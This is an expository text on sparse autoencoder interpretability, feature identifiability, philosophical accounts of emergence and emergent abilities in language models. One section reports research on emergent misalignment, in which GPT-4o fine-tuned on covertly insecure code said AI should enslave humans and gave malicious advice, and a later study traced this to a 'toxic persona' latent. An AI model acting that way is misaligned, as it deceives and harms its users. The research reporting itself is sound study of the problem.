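The sparsity penalty can favour a description that the network does not use. In the layer with the eggs and cubes, a red egg gives the activation vector (1, 1). Separate latents for "red" and "egg" each need an activation of 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single "red egg" latent would point halfway between the two directions and need an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty would be about $1.41\lambda$. Both descriptions reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the loss is lower with the merged latent. Merging also helps a TopK autoencoder, because it frees a place for another latent.

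Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. Merging them into one latent for each colour-shape pair takes nine latents instead of six, so it is worthwhile only when the autoencoder has spare latents.

The distortion can occur without extra latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built activation vectors from four known features at right angles, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. Chanin and colleagues then let the second feature occur only with the first, as the word "short" occurs only where a word starts with S. The first feature's latent became inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's latent pointed in a mixture of the two directions. This is called feature absorption.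 Latents matching these two features would have an average total activation of $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ per input, while the learned latents have about $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41 = 0.27$, with no loss of accuracy.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. In a public autoencoder for the model's third layer, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". As a classifier for that property it scored 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. But it was inactive on the token "short", where latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead. Deleting latent 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than deleting any other latent did. After they removed the part of its direction along a probe for "starts with S", deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the latent for "short" also carried the information about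 the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents or fewer active ones. Their measure counts only cases in which a single latent takes over completely, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is. Someone who labels latents by looking at the inputs that activate them will not notice absorption, because those examples leave out the inputs on which a latent should have activated but didn't.

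### What larger autoencoders find

Feature splitting is a less harmful change. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger autoencoder, it was replaced by three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Chanin and colleagues likewise found separate latents for tokens starting with "L" and with "l". Anyone who needs one feature for the letter can combine the two, whereas fixing absorption this way requires already knowing which tokens are missing.

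Leask and colleagues asked whether such changes ever stop. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit can be divided into smaller ones. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it increases the error, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, and adding the latent duplicates it. In practice, they sorted latents by whether their direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any direction in the smaller autoencoder, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

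Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder for GPT-2, 657 had no close match in an autoencoder half its size. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on other inputs. The larger autoencoder's error differed less, at 2.52 and 2.23. Small autoencoders therefore miss features that larger ones capture, and the error was still falling at the largest size that Leask and colleagues tried.

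To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of an existing one. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It described the direction for Albert Einstein with latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. They also gave a language model descriptions of the second autoencoder's latents for a direction and asked it to pick the matching original latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

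This is decent evidence that large autoencoders merge simpler features, but the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It also broke the Android operating system down into a mixture of mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The decomposition would look much the same if the network had a separate variable for Einstein whose direction was close to those for scientists and German things. A network could arrange its directions this way because it would be useful for similar ideas to have similar effects.

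### Different seeds, different latents

A more direct test of uniqueness is to train the same autoencoder twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with about 32,000 latents, on the same layer of a small Pythia model. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. To match the latents, which have no natural order, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder weights and the decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

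The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. When nine autoencoders were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones also had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its similarity to the latent matched to it in the other autoencoder was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents.

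These percentages depend on how the researcher builds and trains the autoencoder. Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Seed dependence is thus partly due to particular designs. But agreement falls as autoencoders grow, which is evidence against the idea that size alone would lead to one correct set of features.

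*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) made the disagreement look less arbitrary. It estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The latents unlikely to reappear were concentrated in subspaces of relatively few dimensions that did reappear. The weekday circle in Mistral 7B shows how this could happen. If points lie evenly around a circle, an autoencoder can cover them with three latents 120 degrees apart. Rotating all three by the same angle gives an equally good set, so the starting weights decide which set training finds, but the plane containing the circle stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the general idea in a synthetic model, where autoencoders found the right subspace but different latents within it.

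They also pooled the distinct latents from several runs and obtained more stable autoencoders that explained as much variance as before. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead proposes constraining the autoencoder's weights during training. Such methods make runs agree, but this does not show that the shared latents are variables of the network, since a bias common to all runs, such as the tendency to merge features, would also produce agreement.

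### Autoencoders for untrained networks

The usual evidence that latents correspond to something real is that people can understand them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this evidence on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the random models. For a sample of latents from each autoencoder, one language model wrote descriptions and then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activate the latent.

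In the larger models, descriptions of latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. A control that gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token scored near chance, so the test was not simply too easy. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of many items that each occur rarely, such as particular words, and that a random network mostly preserves this structure or even adds to it. An autoencoder can then recover the structure whether or not the network uses it.

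The latents from the two kinds of network differed, however. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, whereas in the random models they still mostly responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing models, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their result therefore undermines average description scores as evidence, but it does not show that the latents of trained networks are artefacts.

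Shi and colleagues report a related control from 2026, in which Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network but kept the autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values. The autoencoder still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common evaluations.

Heap and colleagues call for measures of how abstract a latent is, and Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) propose one in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*. They calculate how strongly a latent's activation depends on each earlier token, then measure how widely that influence is spread. The score is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. In pairs of one latent that depends on context and one that depends on particular tokens, the contextual latent scored higher 73 to 84% of the time. Lin and colleagues then examined latents that other researchers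 had used to defend a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Most of the effective latents tracked position in the text and did not recognise harmful intent.

### What the strong feature hypothesis requires

All this counts against a tool, and how far it also counts against features depends on what one means by a feature. Sceptics within the field use the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the view that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a network. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature the network uses is a direction. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that people can grasp without studying the rest of the network, and that the network's knowledge consists entirely of such features.

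Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. For example, part of a network might repeat an operation four times and keep count with a direction in activation space. The count would be a real variable, but it would correspond to nothing in the text, and the inputs that activated it would seem to have nothing in common. A list of labels based on activating inputs would omit or mislabel it.

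The claim that all knowledge is stored in explicit variables is even weaker. A chess program may choose one move over another because a search through thousands of continuations gave the first a better average result. The program in some sense knows that the move is better, but no variable contains the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit, meaning that it shows in a system's behavior but isn't written down anywhere inside it. If language models have much tacit knowledge, even a perfect catalogue of their variables would not reveal everything they are disposed to do, so nobody could use it to establish that a model will never lie.

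A realist about features can give up all of this and still claim that the network's computation has certain variables, which some decompositions get right and others do not. On this view, sparse autoencoders fail because they measure those variables badly. The absorption experiment is good evidence for this view, because Chanin and colleagues put four features into their data and the autoencoder still found something else. Two autoencoders could then disagree even if the network has true features, just as two poor surveys of the same coastline can disagree. But the argument depends on knowing the features in advance, which nobody does for GPT-2. The experiment also gives no reason to think that GPT-2 has a similar list to find.

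Pluralists deny that a network must have one correct list of features. Williams and colleagues compare networks with living things, which biologists study at many levels, from molecules and cells to organisms and ecosystems. Neuroscientists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple component when they explain a brain circuit, or they can explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic. On this view, researchers regard feature splitting as an anomaly only because they assume that one level of detail must be correct. A latent for mathematics and separate latents for algebra and geometry could all be legitimate, each for its own purposes.

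This account of splitting is persuasive, but it fits the other results less well. Organs and cells are at different levels of description, whereas two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, are at the same level. A latent for "starts with S, except in 'short'" also does not belong to a useful level of description, because anyone who used it to predict what the model knows about spelling would get "short" wrong. Pluralists can reject that latent by their own standard of prediction and control, which realists can also accept. The two sides still disagree about whether only one decomposition would remain after researchers discarded every one that makes false predictions about interventions, and neither has shown which is true for a language model.

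### When latent factors are identifiable

Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, study a version of this question that allows proofs. They assume that unobserved factors $c$ produce the observations $x$ through an unknown function $g$, so $x = g(c)$, and try to establish when $c$ can be worked out from $x$. The factors are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling if any two solutions that fit the evidence differ only in the order of the factors and the scale of each one. To apply this to a network, they treat its activation vectors as the observations.

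Without further assumptions, a network does not have one correct set of features, as Joshi and colleagues note, citing proofs from 1999 and 2019. Suppose, for example, that a layer stores two independent factors along perpendicular axes, and each factor follows the same bell curve. The activation vectors then form a round cloud. Rotating the axes by any angle gives two new factors that are also independent, follow the same bell curve and fit every vector equally well. More data makes the cloud denser but does not reveal the original axes.

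Sparsity can break this symmetry. If each factor is zero on most inputs, most vectors lie along one axis or another, and the axes show up as spokes. How sparse the factors must be depends on their directions. A standard condition from the theory of sparse signals uses the spark of a set of directions. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the set that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with non-zero weights equals zero. If at most $k$ factors are active at once and the spark is greater than $2k$, no two different combinations of at most $k$ factors produce the same vector. If two did, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero, which a spark greater than $2k$ rules out.

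In the earlier example of superposition, the five directions spread evenly around a plane have a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The condition therefore guarantees recovery only when one feature is active at a time. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is $w_1 + w_3 = 0.618\,w_2$, the same vector that feature 2 produces alone at strength 0.618. No decoder could distinguish these two cases from the activation vector, and one that favors sparse solutions would return feature 2.

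*Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the spark condition to networks trained to classify data generated by sparse factors. Under its assumptions, the activations of such a network preserve enough information for a search for the sparsest solution to recover every factor. This is the most favourable kind of result for realists, because it gives a reason to expect that the activations contain one correct set of features. However, the proof assumes that the directions are already known, whereas a sparse autoencoder must also learn them from the activations.

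Theoretical work on that harder task is less encouraging. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the directions must not overlap too much, and it is poorly understood whether the directions autoencoders learn meet this requirement. The paper also argues that the usual one-step encoder is too simple to find the solutions the theory covers. Olshausen and Field's method had an advantage here because it ran a search for each image. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, but only if no two directions have a positive overlap. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers cases with more features than neurons and an unknown number of features. It also limits how many features an input may contain, and the set it identifies is the smallest one that accounts for the data.

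The smallest or sparsest account may not be the one the network uses. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $r$ the direction for the word "short", so that the data contain the vectors $s$ and $s + r$. A dictionary with the directions $s$ and $s + r$ describes every vector with one active latent, while a dictionary with $s$ and $r$ needs two for "short". A procedure that looks for the sparsest description will choose the first dictionary even with unlimited data and a perfect search. In this example, absorption results from the objective, so better training would not remove it.

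Other kinds of data can help where sparsity is not enough. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. "Short" and "shore" both start with S, so if features combine by addition, subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels the part along $s$ and leaves what is specific to each word. The concepts that vary across the pairs are provably identifiable up to reordering and rescaling, but the proof does not extend to concepts that always vary together. If every pair that changes the sentiment of a text also changes its topic, the method will recover some mixture of the two.

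Joshi and colleagues conclude that what researchers can identify depends on what they can do to the system. They compare two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. On this account, identifiability concerns which structure the evidence determines and does not settle what exists. Someone studying a network can intervene on it as well as run it on natural text.

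The evidence may also determine a larger structure without determining its parts. For the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues' interventions are evidence that the whole plane represents the day of the week. If every rotation of three latents within the plane reconstructs the activations equally well and makes the same predictions about interventions, then there is no fact about which three are correct, and it is not an error for an autoencoder to return a different three each time it is trained.

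## What emergence means

People often use "emergent" for structures that span many neurons, such as the weekday plane in Mistral 7B. They also use the word for a skill that appears partway through training, for one that only large models have, and for behaviour that nobody expected. These uses involve at least five ideas, and a network can fit some but not others.

Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer only to predict the next character in written lists of moves from real chess games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to play. Linear probes could read the positions of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill from its activations. When Karvonen added a vector for high skill to the activations, the network won up to 2.6 times as often.

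### Strong emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a large-scale phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the smaller parts. He kept this definition in *Strong and weak emergence*, a 2006 book chapter. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs additional laws that connect brain states to experiences.

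A neural network's ability to play chess is not strongly emergent. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the network's reply to a position, with pencil and paper if they have enough time, and its replies in enough positions determine how well it plays. This argument doesn't show whether the network has experiences while it plays.

Some philosophers add that a strongly emergent whole must influence its parts beyond the combined activity of those parts. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and doubts that any science needs it. Such an influence would be easy to notice in a network, because the computer's result would differ from the calculation it was carrying out. For example, a neuron in a chess network might take the value 0.9 whenever the network is about to win a queen, even though the weights and inputs give an activation of 0.7. Nobody has reason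 to think that such differences occur, apart from tiny rounding errors.

Havlík (2025) seems to disagree in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that the abilities of deep networks are genuinely emergent because nobody can derive them analytically from the activity of single neurons. He points to the nonlinear steps between layers and to training's sensitivity to its initial weights, citing a finding that changing one of them by about $10^{-10}$ can affect the result as much as replacing them all. But he accepts that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, unless someone deliberately adds randomness. His evidence is that there is no shortcut from neurons to behaviour, which supports a weaker kind of emergence.

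### Weak emergence

Bedau calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if one can derive it from the starting conditions and the rules for the parts, but only by simulating the system. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three.

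It is easy to see that a two-by-two block of living cells never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, grows and scatters debris for 1,103 steps before settling into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run it. Bedau stresses that this is not due to human limitations, since even a being who calculated far faster than any person would have to go through the steps. He admits he has no proof that a shortcut is impossible, but thinks the evidence is good enough without one.

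The chess network's choice of move in a position probably passes this test, because nobody knows a quicker way to work it out from the weights than running the network. Other properties of the network fail the test. For example, its probabilities for the next character always add up to 1, which follows directly from the formula in the last step.

A good explanation of the network can leave its chess ability weakly emergent, depending on how researchers find the explanation. Bedau describes measuring how often random starting grids soon produce a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally. The measured frequency supports a simple law about gliders, but because the law comes from watching simulations, the appearance of gliders is still weakly emergent. Similarly, the chess ability is still weakly emergent when researchers find a small model of how the network picks moves by running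 the network and probing its activations. If someone derived that model from the weights alone, the ability would no longer be weakly emergent.

Passing the test shows little about chess, because an untrained network with random weights passes too. It prefers some absurd first move, and finding out which one also takes a simulation. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is common and that many weakly emergent properties are uninteresting.

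### New properties and unexpected ones

Many scientists use "emergence" in a simpler sense, to mean that a whole has properties its parts lack. The usual source is Philip Anderson's essay "More is different" (1972), which argues that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Anderson accepted that chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but denied that one could infer chemistry from them. In *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022), eight scientists describe examples from their own fields. The physicist Ross McKenzie, in *Emergence* (2025), treats novelty as the defining feature of emergence. His example is a piece of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not. The piece's mass is not emergent, because it is the sum of the atoms' masses.

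The chess network passes this test, since none of its neurons plays chess. But Chalmers points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack. McKenzie mentions a stricter test, which compares the system with one whose parts are in random states. If someone shuffled the chess network's weights, it would almost certainly stop playing sensible moves. This test distinguishes the trained network's ability from the untrained network's absurd first move, which is no more remarkable than any other random network's first move.

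Another common meaning is that a property is unexpected. Chalmers uses "weak emergence" for this, so his term and Bedau's are not interchangeable. In an early note, he concluded that "Emergence is a psychological property", because it depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. McKenzie also treats surprise as subjective, and distinguishes three things that people mean when they say that a property is unpredictable:

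- **Logical.** Nobody can calculate the property from the parts and their interactions.
- **Historical.** Nobody predicted it before someone observed it.
- **Dynamical.** Tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later.

The logical claim is false for the finished chess network. The dynamical claim is plausible for training, given the sensitivity that Havlík describes. Whether the historical claim is true depends on what the person making the prediction knew. A researcher who knew that a small transformer trained on Othello games tracks the board would have expected something similar for chess, but few people would have expected it in 1990. Research on the "emergent abilities" of large language models often uses a version of the historical claim, that researchers could not have predicted an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. How sudden such abilities look depends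 partly on how researchers score the task.

### A simpler description with its own variables

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a claim of emergence needs at least a coarse-graining, which replaces many fine-grained variables with fewer that ignore some of the differences between them. The new variables must also predict the system's behaviour well enough that the details no longer matter, which the paper calls screening off. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, and the positions of individual molecules would add nothing useful. The paper argues that neither surprise nor a sudden jump in performance should count as emergence.

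Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when a system shows emergence: a new organisation as the system grows, an abrupt transition, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of an ability on different tasks. They also distinguish systems like crystals, whose order comes from simple, nearly identical parts, from systems like brains and language models, whose parts each adapt to a complicated environment. The environment's complexity is part of the explanation for an adapted system's complex abilities. They say that if extensive training in effect programs the overall property, people would hardly call it emergent.

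Chalmers had a similar worry about ordinary software. He wanted to restrict emergence to cases where simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce something complex. This rules out a COBOL program, because a programmer put the complexity there. He counted neural networks as emergent because both their units and the way they combine seemed simple. But a modern network has a simple layout and millions of separately adjusted weights, so whether its organisation is simple depends on whether one includes the weights.

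By Krakauer and colleagues' criterion, the board positions in the chess network are a better candidate for emergence than its play. Training directly rewarded the network for predicting moves, but the board never appeared in the data. The board also greatly compresses the activations, since it replaces the whole activation vector with 64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece.

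One could test whether the board variables screen off the details by comparing different move orders that reach the same position. In one game, White moves the queen's pawn two squares, Black does the same, and White then moves the queen's bishop's pawn two squares. In another, White makes the same two moves in the opposite order. If the board variables are enough, the network should give the same probabilities for Black's next move in both games. If its predictions differ, they depend on something else, such as what kind of player usually opens that way. Karvonen's skill variable suggests that the board alone isn't enough, but the board and skill together might be.

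Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about the similar case of Othello. They note that another study described the network's internal board as a large "bag of heuristics", and they call the evidence that the board affects its predictions weak. That seems too harsh, because Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg read the board with probes and changed the network's predicted moves by adding vectors to its activations. Krakauer and colleagues' doubt about how compact the description is seems better founded.

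### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether a large-scale description captures causes better than a small-scale one. McKenzie describes their measure, effective information, for systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. An experimenter sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and observes what happens next. Effective information is the amount that knowing which state was set tells the experimenter about the next state:

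$$\mathrm{EI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ holds the probabilities of each next state after setting state $i$, $\bar p$ is the average of these lists, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

Suppose a system has states A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to one of those three at random, each with probability 1/3. From D it stays at D. Averaged over the four starting states, each next state has probability 1/4, so $H(\bar p) = 2$ bits. The entropy of the next state is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits after A, B or C and 0 after D, so the average is $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1.585 \approx 1.19$ bits. The effective information is about $2 - 1.19 = 0.81$ bits.

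If we treat A, B and C as a single state X, then X always leads to X and D always leads to D. Setting X and D equally often gives $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. The coarser description gives a higher value, which Hoel and colleagues call causal emergence. The idea resembles an older one in philosophy, that a good cause should be no more detailed than its effect requires.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst objected in 2021 that the gain depends on assuming that the experimenter sets every state equally often. He concluded that the measure supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns our knowledge of the system. In the example, the assumption means choosing X half the time, which amounts to choosing A, B and C one sixth of the time each, instead of a quarter of the time each as in the first calculation.

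| Description | How often the experimenter sets each state | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1/4 each | 0.81 |
| X, D | 1/2 each | 1.00 |
| X, D | 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.81 |
| A, B, C, D | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 | 1.00 |

When the two descriptions use the same interventions, they give the same information, so the whole gain comes from changing the interventions. In general, grouping states can't increase the information unless the interventions also change.

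Hoel had already accepted part of this point in 2017, when he compared a large-scale description to a code that makes better use of a noisy communication channel. No choice of interventions can get more than 1 bit out of the four states, and the grouped description reaches this maximum with the simplest choice. In 2022, Renzo Comolatti and Hoel responded to the suspicion that causal emergence is a quirk of one measure by testing more than a dozen measures of causation, and they found cases of it with all of them. But they also showed that these measures share a few basic ingredients, so their agreement is weaker support than a dozen independent measures would give. In 2025, Hoel proposed a revised theory that divides a system's causal workings among its scales and calculates what each contributes.

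Effective information is still useful for comparing groupings. If we group A with B and C with D, and set each pair half the time, the information falls to about 0.08 bits, although each of the four states comes up a quarter of the time, as before. This grouping hides whether the system is at D, which is the only difference that matters. The measure is a reasonable guide to which details we can ignore, but a higher value does not show that the larger scale has causal powers of its own.

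Applying the calculation to the chess network is harder. The network's computation has no randomness when its weights are fixed, so a coarser description can't gain by averaging out noise. It could still gain if many activation vectors have the same effect. If A, B and C always led to A, and D to D, the calculation would again give 0.81 bits before grouping and 1 bit after. However, activation space has no outer limit, so an experimenter can't choose evenly from all of it. Any distribution they pick will favour some vectors over others, and the answer may depend on that choice.

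### Whether features are emergent

The position along the direction for grammatical number is a large-scale variable over many neurons, much as pressure is over molecules. It is not strongly emergent, because anyone with the activation vector can calculate it. That calculation is a weighted sum, so by McKenzie's standard the position looks more like the mass of a piece of gold than its shine. Its role might be new, since it indicates whether the subject is plural and affects the choice of verb, which a single neuron may not do reliably.

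Calling a feature emergent should mean more than calling it a coarse-graining, because any direction, even a random one, ignores most differences between activation vectors. Krakauer and colleagues' criterion adds that the ignored differences don't matter for what comes next. Researchers can test this for the number direction by collecting many activation vectors with the same position along it and checking whether the model prefers "is" to "are" by the same margin each time. If the margin varies widely, the direction may still influence the verb, but the rest of the vector is still needed to predict it. Superposition makes it unlikely that the position perfectly screens off the rest of the vector, because other active features interfere with the reading.

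The criterion also requires a shorter description, which is a problem for sparse autoencoders. Leask and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 128 times as many variables as the layer it described. Its description of each token may still be shorter, since few latents are active at a time. But Krakauer and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who found that the mechanisms behind even simple responses seemed to need an enormous causal graph. If a faithful description needs a vast number of variables, the network as a whole has no simple large-scale theory like the one for water in a pipe, though each feature may still help to explain particular outputs.

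"Emergent" can also mean that a feature formed during training without anyone designing it. "Learned" already means this, without suggesting that the feature screens off anything.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues introduced another use of the word in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't tell the user. When they asked it about unrelated things, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned. In a comparison experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misalignment did not appear.

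In this phrase, "emergent" means that a model generalised from narrow training in an unexpected way. It doesn't refer to the model's size or to a comparison between the network and its neurons. If anything, the "parts" are the training examples, none of which is about enslaving anyone. The comparison experiment suggests that the model learned something about the kind of character who would secretly give people insecure code. A researcher who had thought of this explanation in advance might have found the result less surprising, and it would then no longer be unpredictable in the historical sense.

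Krakauer and colleagues' criterion could still apply, because one internal variable might account for many kinds of bad answer. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a candidate, which they describe in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training of this kind, and found several latents associated with misaligned characters. One for a "toxic persona" controlled the misaligned behaviour most strongly. This is evidence of a shared cause, but it does not yet show screening off, which would require that models trained on different kinds of bad example give similarly misaligned answers whenever the latent is equally active.

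## Abilities that appear as models grow

Most claims about emergence in language models concern model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. This second claim doesn't follow from the first. A child who can't reach a shelf at six may reach it at eight, and a parent with a growth chart could have predicted roughly when.

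### What the early plots showed

Wei and colleagues collected published results for five families of language models from 2020 to 2022 and plotted each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it. Each prompt gave a few solved examples before the question. On eight tasks, the scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, a set of exam questions called MMLU, and Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. These are some of the sizes at which abilities first appeared:

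| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

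Wei and colleagues held that the size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored near chance, perhaps because PaLM had better training data or a different design.

### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument has four steps:

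1. As models grow, their loss per token falls smoothly. For illustration, they let it follow a power law, $\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative.
2. The probability of the correct token is $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many benchmarks give credit only if every token in the answer is correct. If the answer has $L$ tokens and errors are independent, the score is about $p^L$.
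4. Researchers test few model sizes, often on few questions, so a steep stretch of this curve can look like a jump from nothing.

For an answer of ten tokens, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model in the first row gets most of its tokens right, but on a test of 100 questions it would more likely than not score zero.

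We can run the same calculation backwards on a published result. Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If we treat each answer as three independent tokens, the token accuracies are the cube roots, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Token accuracy rises 21 percentage points over the first step, which is about one doubling in size, and 50 points over the second, which is nearly four doublings. It therefore rose no faster per doubling in the range where the score rose most. This is only a rough estimate, since errors aren't independent and some of the sums have four digits.

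Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice and the score depends on a threshold. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31 scores 0, and a tiny improvement raises the score to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case as a hidden score $z = a \log s + b$ that rises steadily with scale $s$, and a benchmark that records only whether $z$ exceeds a threshold. But on a test with many questions, the average jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

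Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument in three ways. First, they had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as the models grew. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as $p^L$ predicts. Only four model sizes were available, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a smooth curve could easily look like a jump.

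Second, they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so this pattern is more telling than it would be if most tasks used only those two. When they rescored the LaMDA family's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

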